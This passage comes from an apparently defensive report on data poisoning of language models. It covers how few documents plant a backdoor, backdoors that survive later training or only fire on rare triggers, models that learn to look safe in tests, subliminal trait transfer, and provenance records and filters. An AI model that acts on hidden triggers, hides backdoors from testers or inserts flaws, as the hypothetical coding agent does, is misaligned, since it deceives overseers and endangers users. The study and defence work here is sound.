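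Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. In the simulation, this removed almost all the artificial-looking poison. Gibberish of the general kind Souly and colleagues used survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents. Ordinary false or biased claims survived in 65 per cent, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting would probably stop the best-known attack but do little against propaganda.

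Graf and colleagues then trained models on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.001 per cent of the data, it raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The same share shifted the preference by only 3 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights. The larger model may have shifted more because it learned more from each example, or because it trained on about 20 times as much text and therefore about 20 times as much poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, its shift shrank to about 2 points.

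### Is a large corpus any protection?

A defender should not count on corpus size to stop a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues found no sign that more clean text helped in corpora ranging from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The K2 flagship has about 29 times as many weights as their largest model and trained on about 58 times as many tokens in its first phase alone. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents would make up about three tokens in every 100 million. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this holds at that scale. Dilution might start to matter somewhere above 13 billion weights, but the existing results give no reason to rely on it.

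A larger training set can even help the attacker. If a developer collects ten times as many web pages and planted documents are equally common among the new ones, the number of poisoned documents rises tenfold while their share stays the same. The success of a simple backdoor seems to depend on the number, not the share. Developers should therefore judge their defences by how many poisoned documents could remain. Screening that removes 99 per cent of 25,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

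A large corpus is better protection against general degradation, as long as it has plenty of clean text on the subjects under attack. Graf and colleagues warn that poison could more easily saturate languages with little text online. Fine-tuning datasets need particular care because a few dozen poisoned examples may be enough, although an attacker usually needs inside access to change them.

It is much less clear how far the fixed-number rule applies to the behaviours that would worry a defender most. Gibberish and language-switching are easy to learn and measure, but a secret loyalty would have to guide a model's choices in situations its training data never described. None of these studies tried to plant a secret loyalty, and none followed planted text all the way from a web page through crawling, curation, pretraining and post-training to a working backdoor in a large model.

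## Why corruption can go unnoticed for months or years

A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and the resulting model may then behave normally until someone supplies the trigger. The corruption can therefore last far longer than the intrusion or web posting that caused it. Security teams measure such delays as dwell time:

**dwell time = date of discovery − date the compromise began**

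The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers ordinary intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Those who wanted to stay hidden lasted much longer, with a median of 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders lasting, stealthy access, averaged 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that this leaves them unable to see how such an intruder got in.

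The overall median time to detection is a poor guide to how long a corrupted model can go unnoticed. It includes ransomware attacks, where the attackers have to announce themselves to get paid. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attackers. Someone who poisons a model has no such reason to reveal the attack. The median also leaves out undiscovered intrusions.

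Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for corrupted models, and there are too few publicly confirmed cases to calculate one. Even in the ByteDance intern case, accounts of how long the interference lasted differ by more than three months.

### Three periods instead of one

A single dwell time also leaves out differences that are important for a trained model. The following timeline is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

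| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An intruder gets into the developer's data store |
| 10 | The intruder alters a dataset |
| 14 | The security team finds the intruder and shuts off access |
| 60 | A training run begins to use the dataset |
| 150 | Training ends and the developer releases the model |
| 400 | The trigger appears and the model misbehaves for the first time |
| 430 | Investigators trace the behaviour to the dataset |
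| 500 | The developer withdraws the last model trained on it |

The intruder had access for 14 days. The corrupted data and weights were in use for 440 days, from the start of the training run to the last withdrawal. The harmful behaviour lay inactive for at least 250 days, from the end of training to its first appearance.

Removing the intruder ended the access but left the altered dataset in place. A report on the intrusion would record a dwell time of 14 days, exactly the median, and the security team could reasonably be satisfied with that. But the altered dataset went undetected for 420 days, and by then logs kept for 90 days would no longer show who had changed it.

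Not every attack has all three periods. An outsider who poisons a web page never enters the developer's systems, so there is no access to shut off. A planted political slant may show from the first day, with no inactive period, and still go unnoticed because nobody realises it was planted.

### The fast16 case

The word "discovery" is ambiguous, because people can notice that something is wrong, or even possess the malicious file, without understanding what happened. For example, the malware fast16, which did not attack AI training, secretly corrupted complex calculations whose users had no simple way to check the answers.

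The dates inside the known fast16 files show that programmers built them between June and August 2005. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool listed software that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, so that they could avoid clashing with other hackers. The entry for fast16 read, "Nothing to see here – carry on".

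In October 2017, someone uploaded a sample of the Fast16 malware to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Almost none of them flagged it. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but spent years unable to work out what it did. He and another researcher, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually did so with the help of AI. SentinelOne published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026.

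SentinelOne found that the fast16 malware introduced "small but systematic errors" into the results of high-precision engineering software. An engineer could have exposed the tampering by repeating a calculation on a clean computer. But fast16 spread through the victim's internal network, so a second machine on that network was likely to give the same wrong answer.

Symantec's *Fast16* (May 2026) identified two of the targeted programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec found that fast16 interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations. The table separates these findings from the analysts' inferences.

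| Question | Established | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It falsified the results of certain explosives simulations | It was meant to slow a nuclear weapons programme |
| Which software did it target? | LS-DYNA and AUTODYN | Possibly one other program |
| Who was the victim? | Not established | Probably Iran |
| Who made it? | Not established, though a leaked NSA tool lists its name | The United States, Israel or another ally |
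| Did anyone use it? | Not directly established | Probably, and perhaps for years |

The inference about nuclear weapons is strong because the tampering began only under conditions that match uranium being compressed in a bomb. The case for Iran is more circumstantial. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, bases it on the timing, the access the attackers needed and the focus on uranium, but says he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria.

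The evidence about who made fast16 is weaker still. In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says it was almost certainly made by a state, probably the United States, but he says so briefly and without a detailed argument. The leaked list shows that the NSA knew of fast16 and wanted its own operators to leave it alone. That would make sense if either the NSA or an ally had written it.

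Outsiders cannot tell how long fast16 went undetected, because they don't know when the attackers released it or whether a victim found it and kept quiet. More than 20 years passed between its last known build date and the public analysis, but it cannot have been active for all of that time, because its main component does not run on Windows 7 or later. Stuxnet's dates are much clearer. According to Zero Day, it reached Iranian machines in 2007 and remained undetected for three years.

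The choice of dates also explains much of the disagreement about whether fast16 came before Stuxnet. SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. Zero Day says the two are from the same period, because Stuxnet's developers were already preparing their operation in 2005.

The victims of fast16 may well have noticed the symptoms. Symantec found that fast16 could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that its makers added support for an older version after a newer one. One explanation is that the engineers blamed the newer version for their strange results and went back to the older one, so the attackers added support for that too. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If that explanation is right, the engineers were looking for an innocent cause, as ByteDance's video team did.

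The damage is also uncertain. SentinelOne thought such errors could even contribute to catastrophic accidents, but Albright doubts that the false results ever reached a real device. He expects they wasted the engineers' time and damaged morale.

Once engineers remove fast16, they can rerun a simulation in its original form and get the right answer, but removing malicious code from a training cluster wouldn't repair the weights it had already corrupted.

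### Why a corrupted model gives few signs

A backdoor can stay hidden because nobody supplies its trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents never took the harmful action on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they took it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on versions of the attack tests without the trigger.

Random testing is unlikely to find such behaviour. Suppose that a prompt contains the trigger with probability *p*, and that the model then misbehaves with probability *s*. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* test prompts is:

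**1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ**

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100 million and works 20 per cent of the time, a test of a million prompts has about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing the backdoor. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day would produce the behaviour about once every 50 days, and the user who saw it would have to recognise it as more than an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a secret phrase that never occurs by chance, the behaviour stays inactive until the attacker uses the phrase.

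Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one doesn't necessarily reveal the poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained clean versions of their models. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean version. After all the later training, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on one measure of command-line skill and slightly worse on another. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, similarly found that without the trigger, models with a gibberish backdoor produced gibberish at a rate indistinguishable from that of clean models.

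Comparison with an otherwise identical unpoisoned model is more useful when the corruption affects ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned models to favour certain products or believe certain false facts without a trigger, and measured the effect by comparing them with unpoisoned models. A developer without such a model might see only that its chatbot prefers one brand of printer to another, which it could also have learned from honest reviews.

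The previous model isn't a reliable substitute, because both models may have learned from the same corrupted data. Wikipedia is part of nearly every pretraining corpus, and developers often give it extra weight. They usually train on a saved snapshot of the site. If an editor corrects a malicious change after the snapshot, the change remains in every copy of that snapshot. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that outsiders could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in this way. If a team uses one snapshot for several models, the models will agree with one another, as the computers infected with fast16 did.

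### What later training removes

Even months of further training may not erase what an attacker has planted. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, an influential 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers try to provoke bad behaviour and train it away, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They then looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

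Zhang and colleagues note that Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that opportunity. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights, then post-trained the models on clean data.

Three of the four planted behaviours survived: producing gibberish, revealing private text from the prompt, and favouring particular products or false claims. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned. A backdoor meant to bypass the model's safety training did not measurably survive, which seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. But its trigger still made the models behave oddly, often by producing incoherent text. The researchers suggest the models may have been too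 weak to learn the full behaviour, so more capable ones might keep it.

Two studies from October 2026 followed backdoors in AI agents through each stage of later training. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took finished models, planted a backdoor in each, and then trained them on ordinary software tasks as an unsuspecting customer would. The table shows how often the backdoors worked, in per cent. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

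| Model | Before later training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion weights | 100 | 8 | Not used | 7 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | 100 | 20 | Not used | 20 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion weights | 100 | 7 | Not used | 8 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, more effective trigger | Low | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
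| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, other trigger | Low | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Zhan and colleagues gave each model one attempt per test and Hu and colleagues gave it 32, so the percentages are not directly comparable between the studies, and the pattern within each study is more informative. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor that Zhan's team had planted in finished models, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. In a second test, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but the test used only 100 inputs, so the rise could easily be chance.

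In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor emerged during fine-tuning on clean data. It rarely worked immediately after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format. A developer who tested the base model, found nothing and then trained it only on clean data would have had good reason to think the model was safe.

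Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor in their middle-sized model before handing it over, which raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 76 per cent. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple backdoors weakened as users updated a model, while ones designed to last kept over 99 per cent of their effect. Results for simple backdoors therefore probably overstate how well further training protects against a skilled attacker.

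But the largest model in the study by Zhan and colleagues solved about 34 per cent of a set of programming tasks before the team planted the backdoor and only about 7 per cent afterwards. A customer who compared the altered model with the original would have noticed the drop at once, even without suspecting a backdoor.

### How derived models inherit corruption

A customer may have no original to compare against, because many products start from another company's model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Nothing suggests that either contains a backdoor. If a base model did contain one, products derived from it would still be in use after its developer withdrew it, perhaps at companies the developer had never heard of.

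Corruption may also pass through a model's outputs. Developers often train a "student" model on text from a "teacher" model. If the teacher's answers are openly biased, the student can learn the bias, but a filter has some chance of catching it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that this happened even after filters had removed every meaningful trace of the trait, and that the inherited traits included misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

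In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how many times such a trait could pass from one model to the next. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After discarding any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy produced numbers for the next one, and so on for ten generations.

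When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their students in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 per cent. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the initial drop, the rate fell each generation by an average of about 10 per cent of its previous value. These figures come from only three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of the teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

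The trait could also be present without showing in the models' answers. When the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request), the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference on every question. The usual system prompt had in effect become an accidental trigger, and a tester who left it out and looked only at the answers would have missed the preference.

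Others see this dependence on the prompt as a sign that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. The effect was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Vo and colleagues used low-rank training throughout, so their ten-generation experiment doesn't show whether the effect can occur without it.

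*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, though recent research has found transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. For now, subliminal learning is a plausible way for corruption to spread when a company fine-tunes a model on the outputs of a closely related model. It is much less certain that it would affect a large pretraining run, which normally trains all the weights and may use text from unrelated models. Neither Vo's nor Nief's team tested whether a backdoor with a deliberate trigger could spread this way.

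A compromised model can also damage things other than models. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts subtle security flaws for nine months after its release before its developer finds out. By then, banks and government agencies are using code it has written, and withdrawing the agent does not fix that code.

### What could shorten the delay

AI companies replace their models often, which limits how long any one corrupted model stays in use. The benefit depends on how often the replacement inherits the problem. If a company replaces its model every *T* months, and each new model has the same chance *r* of inheriting the corruption, the average time in use is:

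**T / (1 − r)**

If developers train a new model every six months and each model has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting corruption from the last, the corruption persists for one year on average. If the chance is 90 per cent, it persists for five years. The chance is fairly low when a model starts from fresh weights and newly collected data. It is much higher when developers reuse the old dataset, continue from the old weights, or have the old model write training material for the new one.

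Retraining often helps too, though in Zhan's study even extra fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from the middle-sized model. A developer who sees a backdoor weakening also can't safely estimate when it will be gone. In tests by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps of clean training.

Better filters can catch poisoned data that earlier versions missed, if developers run them on their old datasets. Even a crude filter can help by accident. Vo and colleagues had one teacher model that kept answering in words when they asked for numbers. Their filter discarded nearly everything it wrote, and the teacher's preference for owls did not spread to later models in the chain.

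Detection is improving in other areas of security. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024. AI also helped explain fast16, a malicious program that experts had failed to understand for years. But analysts can examine intrusions and malicious programs much more directly than a model's weights.

Replacing models frequently can even make discovery less likely. A company that retires a poisoned model for ordinary commercial reasons has no cause to investigate it, and may keep using the same poisoned dataset for years.

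## Finding poisoned data through records and screening

A poisoned dataset can damage every model trained on it while it stays in use, so developers have good reason to check the data itself. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on security in AI-assisted programming, points out that software can examine each document in a dataset, but nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry.

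An organisation can use records to check whether its data is what it approved, and screening to check whether the approved data is harmful. If an intruder replaces a file after approval, a record can expose the change even if the new text looks harmless. But if a crawler copies a poisoned web page and the developer approves the crawl, the page will match the records and only screening could find it.

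### Recording what went into a dataset

The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint that developers use for checkpoints. A large dataset is spread over thousands of files, so a developer can hash each file, list the hashes and then hash the list. This final hash identifies the whole dataset. If somebody changes even a comma in one document, the final hash changes, and comparing the old and new lists shows which file is different. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recomputing the hashes periodically.

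The list also reveals missing files. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) notes that attackers can erase part of a dataset as well as add to it. If someone deleted every article critical of a certain company, a filter would find nothing wrong with the articles that remained.

A hash protects a file only if someone checks the file against it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four leading AI coding agents that security researchers disclosed in September 2026. Each plugin was tied to the hash of a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they installed matched that hash.

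Anyone who can alter both the data and the stored hash can make them match again. Write-once storage helps because nobody can overwrite existing files. A correction creates a new version and leaves the old one available for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne would also keep copies in distant locations and require several people to approve any change. The copies protect against an attack on one site, but they will all contain any poison that was present before copying.

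A team can also sign each dataset version it approves by using a secret key to sign the list of hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to exactly that list, but the signature does not show who used the key. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials on 1 June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages under a Red Hat name, with signatures meant to guarantee their origin. Someone who stole a data team's signing key could likewise sign a poisoned dataset.

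A dataset goes through many filtering, cleaning and mixing steps between the crawl and the training run. A useful log records, for each step, the hashes of the input and output, the exact code and settings, and the person who ran it. Most of these steps produce the same output every time, so an auditor can rerun one and compare hashes, which is much easier than repeating part of a training run. If poison turns up later, the log can help investigators find the step that introduced it. Steps in which an AI model rewrites text are harder to repeat, so the developer should keep the rewritten text as well.

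Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording each web page's address and when it was collected. If a website turns out to be malicious, the developer can find everything that came from it in every dataset. If vandals altered an encyclopedia for two days, the developer can use the collection times to identify which copies to check. Some public datasets consist only of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. Checking each download against a hash of the original page would reveal later changes, but it would also reject pages whose owners had only corrected a typo.

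Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model generated each synthetic example, because of subliminal learning between closely related models. The record also helps in simpler cases, such as when a model that wrote training data turns out to have a backdoor and the developer needs to find all its text. The K2 models learned from about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and it would be very hard to pick out one model's writing from that much text without labels.

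| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone hashed it | Whether the file was sound at that time |
| Write-once storage | Nobody has overwritten the stored copy | Whether the training run used that copy |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this version | Whether that person had the right to use the key, or knew what the data contained |
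| Log of transformations | Which steps produced the dataset | Whether someone left a step out of the log |
| Web address and time | Where and when the crawler found the text | Who wrote it, and why |
| Generating model | Which model produced the text | Whether that model was itself corrupted |

Even when they are perfect, these records don't show whether the original text was harmful. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly notes that signatures, hashes and histories of where data came from improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model will behave safely.

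### Tracking everything the model reads

Even a complete history of a dataset does not show what the training run read. Someone with access to the cluster could add a file that was not in any approved version. To rule this out, the training software has to log every batch it loads, and the people who run the job must not be able to edit the log.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares companies that track all their training data in a tamper-proof way with companies that do not. It assumes that both audit their finished models and prevent anyone from swapping them for others. It concludes that companies without the tracking will ultimately be unable to prevent catastrophic poisoning reliably, and should rely on their other defences only until they have built a tracking system.

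This judgement comes from what Forethought calls a rough research note, and no experiment supports it yet. It is still plausible, because a filter cannot remove data that never passes through it. A full log also gives auditors text to search, whereas without one they have to find an unknown behaviour by studying the model alone. Forethought thinks companies will probably have such tracking by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, since advanced AI could speed up the engineering, but it is less confident if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

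### Filters and outlier tests

A developer that knows exactly what is in a dataset still has to look for poison. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, group the defences by when they take place. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour reliable examples or limit the influence of doubtful ones. After training, they can look for signs of poisoning in the model.

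Most screening happens before training and relies on filters. A filter scores each document, using fixed rules or a classifier trained on good and bad examples, and flags those that score above a cutoff. Developers already use such filters to improve quality, but Graf and colleagues found that these did not single out poisoned pages, so developers need filters made specifically to catch poison.

Classifiers can only learn from kinds of poison that somebody has already seen. Outlier tests try to avoid this limitation by looking for documents that differ from the rest. The software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures how far that list is from the average for similar documents, and calculates:

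**outlier score = (document's distance − average distance) / standard deviation of the distances**

The standard deviation measures how widely the distances normally vary. If the distances follow a bell curve, a cutoff of about 3.1 standard deviations flags one document in 1,000, even when the dataset contains no poison. This happens because some legitimate documents are unusual, and poems, old dialects and rare programming languages are likely to be flagged. The cutoff may also miss poison that looks ordinary, such as a false claim in plain English.

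Discarding every outlier would also remove useful rare text, a trade-off similar to the one Halder and colleagues found in their simplified model. Outlier tests are therefore better for choosing which documents to inspect more closely than for deciding which to delete.

### Why most alarms are false

Anand says that a few hundred files can easily escape notice because training data is so large and varied. When poison is this rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly clean documents. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, somewhat more than the K2 Team's web collection, and 250 of them are poisoned. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones.

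| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | About 248 | Two or three |
| Clean documents | About 10 million | About 9.99 billion |

The chance that a flagged document is actually poisoned is:

**(p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the poisoned share of the corpus, *t* is the share of poisoned documents the filter catches, and *f* is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags. The result is about one in 40,000. At one minute per document, reviewing all 10 million would take one person about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work.

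The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. Losing 0.1 per cent of a corpus would often be harmless, but false alarms tend to cluster. If most of them were in one language with only 20 million documents, the model could lose nearly half its text in that language. Banerjee and Aarne list this among the main unsolved problems in screening, because many filters that work well in small tests discard too much good data from a corpus of trillions of tokens.

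A second filter can make human review practical. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes unrelated mistakes, and examines only the 10 million flagged documents. It would leave about 10,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones, so about one in 42 would be poisoned, and one person could read them all in about a month. Real filters would probably do worse, because both are likely to wrongly flag the same odd but harmless documents.

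The two or three poisoned documents that the first filter missed would probably be too few for a simple backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that even 100 failed in their experiments. So the filter works in this example if the developer is willing to delete what it flags. But this result depends heavily on the filter catching 99 per cent of the poisoned documents. If it caught only half of them because the poison was of an unfamiliar kind, 125 would remain.

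Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic because they consider an attacker who plants far more. They imagine a corpus of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison. If about three millionths of the original text were poisoned, enough would still get through to plant a backdoor. Their calculation assumes that 250 documents would be sufficient in a corpus hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. With the filter in place, the attacker would need to plant about 250,000 poisoned documents instead of 250.

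Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. They suggest that developers should also favour trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. These measures reduce the amount of poison that reaches the filter without anyone having to recognise it. But a model trained mostly on established sources would know less about subjects that only anonymous writers discuss.

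Published work has found poisoned data that screening misses even when defenders know what to look for, so better filters will not solve the whole problem.

### Testing the filters

A filter can also stop working without anyone noticing. An engineer may introduce a bug, or an insider may deliberately replace the filter with a less accurate one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that staff regularly add known malicious samples to check that the filter catches them. If some get through, the filter may be broken or compromised.

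The number of samples determines how much the check can show. A filter that catches a share *t* of poison will catch all *n* samples with probability:

**tⁿ**

A filter that catches 75 per cent of poison has about a 6 per cent chance of catching every sample in a test of ten. With 300 samples, even a filter that catches 99 per cent has only about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all. A perfect score on 300 samples is therefore good evidence that the filter catches at least 99 per cent of the kind of poison tested, but it is not evidence about other kinds.

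The samples should go through the same software as the real data, and staff have to account for every sample before training begins, or the test itself could poison the model. Staff should also measure how many clean documents the filter flags, because a filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Adding new samples from time to time would make it harder for someone to build a filter that recognises little besides the test samples.

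Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to keep the details of their filters secret, so that attackers cannot adapt to them. They suggest giving different teams responsibility for different stages, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They admit that teams that cannot share their work may build worse filters, and that the few people who do understand the whole system gain a lot of power. If one of those few is the saboteur, secrecy makes the sabotage harder for colleagues to spot.

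### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Data attribution works in the opposite direction from screening. It starts with something a model has done and looks for the training examples responsible. One common approach compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for text that shows the behaviour. For one simple training step on a single example:

**fall in the loss on the behaviour ≈ learning rate × (gradient for the example · gradient for the behaviour)**

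The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the step that taught the model the example also made the behaviour more likely. Investigators can repeat the calculation at several checkpoints, add up each example's totals and rank the examples by the sum.

The calculation takes a lot of computation. For the K2 flagship, each gradient contains 379 billion numbers, and nobody could realistically compare 10 billion such gradients. Investigators would first have to narrow the search, for instance to documents that resemble the behaviour or came from a suspicious website. The developer must also have kept the data and the checkpoints. Even then, the result is only a list of suspect documents. If a model gives bad advice about a drug, the highest-ranked examples may be honest articles about the same drug.

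Attribution also has to start from an observed behaviour, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Banerjee and Aarne ask whether defenders could instead start from a behaviour they fear, such as writing insecure code, and search for data that would teach it. They consider this easier than finding every kind of poison, because the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small, but they list it as an open problem.

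Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned data they memorised, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the developer can still search the exact data it used for training, investigators might be able to look there for the leaked text. This would take much less computation than comparing gradients.

### Data from outside suppliers

A developer that buys or downloads a dataset depends on someone else's records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend giving such data extra scrutiny, including data from large commercial suppliers such as Scale AI. They would like suppliers to provide evidence of who handled the data at each stage, or cryptographic guarantees of where it came from, but they say methods for doing this need more research.

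Poisoned data can do more than make a model's answers false or biased. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers at Microsoft, discuss how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. They focus on coding agents, which often have permission to run commands. A company that would never install unknown software on its servers should be similarly careful about the data it uses to train such an agent.

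Attackers can also target the websites that host datasets. Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, confirmed in July 2026 that it had suffered a cyberattack powered by an AI agent, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. Such an attack does not necessarily change the data. A customer who had saved a dataset's hash beforehand could check immediately whether the dataset had changed, while others would have to rely on the host's investigation. A hash published beside the file is less useful, because an intruder might be able to replace both.

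Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to screen thoroughly. Suppose a company buys 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and uses the same filter as before. The filter would flag about 50 poisoned examples and ten clean ones, so about five in six flagged examples would be poisoned. One person could also read the whole dataset in about a month, at a minute per example. Reading will not catch poison that looks innocent, but it is a reasonable precaution for data that strongly shapes a model's behaviour. The company can also train a small test model on the data, although the experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that a clean result would not rule out poisoning.

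### Storage and staff time

A record of the training data needs fairly little storage. A hash is usually 32 bytes, so hashes for 10 billion documents would fill 320 gigabytes, less than half the space of the K2 flagship's finished weights. The 15.1 trillion tokens from the first phase of that model's training would take about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Raw web pages and the intermediate versions of a dataset would need considerably more.

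A complete record of the training run would take much more storage. Banerjee and Aarne describe an ideal system that saves the weights, gradients, settings and data at every step, but they expect it to create major storage bottlenecks. For the K2 flagship, saving only the weights at each of its 450,000 steps would take about 341,000 terabytes, more than 5,000 times as much as the tokens. A developer that cannot store everything should at least keep the data and the order in which the model processed it.

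Write-once storage can also conflict with privacy and copyright law, which may require a developer to delete a person's details or a protected book. The developer could delete the text and keep its hash, which would still identify an exact copy elsewhere, but investigators could no longer read the document to see whether it was poisoned.

Staff time is probably the greater obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and they call for research into versions that are easier to use. A rough calculation suggests that requiring a second approval could be manageable. At ByteDance, engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. If a colleague spent ten minutes checking each change, that would take about 1,600 hours, or three or four employees working full time over those months. Delays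 could cost more than the staff time, because thousands of chips may sit idle until the colleague is free.

Developers can automate most of the record-keeping and save human attention for new suppliers, fine-tuning data and changes to the filters. Record-keeping is harder to postpone than screening. If nobody noted where a document came from or which dataset version a run used, there may be no way to find out afterwards, but developers can do some of the screening years later with a better filter.

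## Testing a finished model for hidden changes

Poisoned data can get past the filters, and a company that downloads somebody else's model usually has no records of its training. In both cases, the finished model is the main evidence available. Testers can prompt it and study its answers, or examine the internal activity behind them, but they should first confirm that they have the right file.

### Checking which weights are running

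When a developer approves a checkpoint for release, it can hash the weights and keep a signed copy of the hash on a separate system. Each time a server loads the model, software hashes the weights again and stops the startup if the two hashes differ, as they will if an intruder has changed even one weight since approval. Hashing the K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes would take a little over six minutes at two gigabytes a second.

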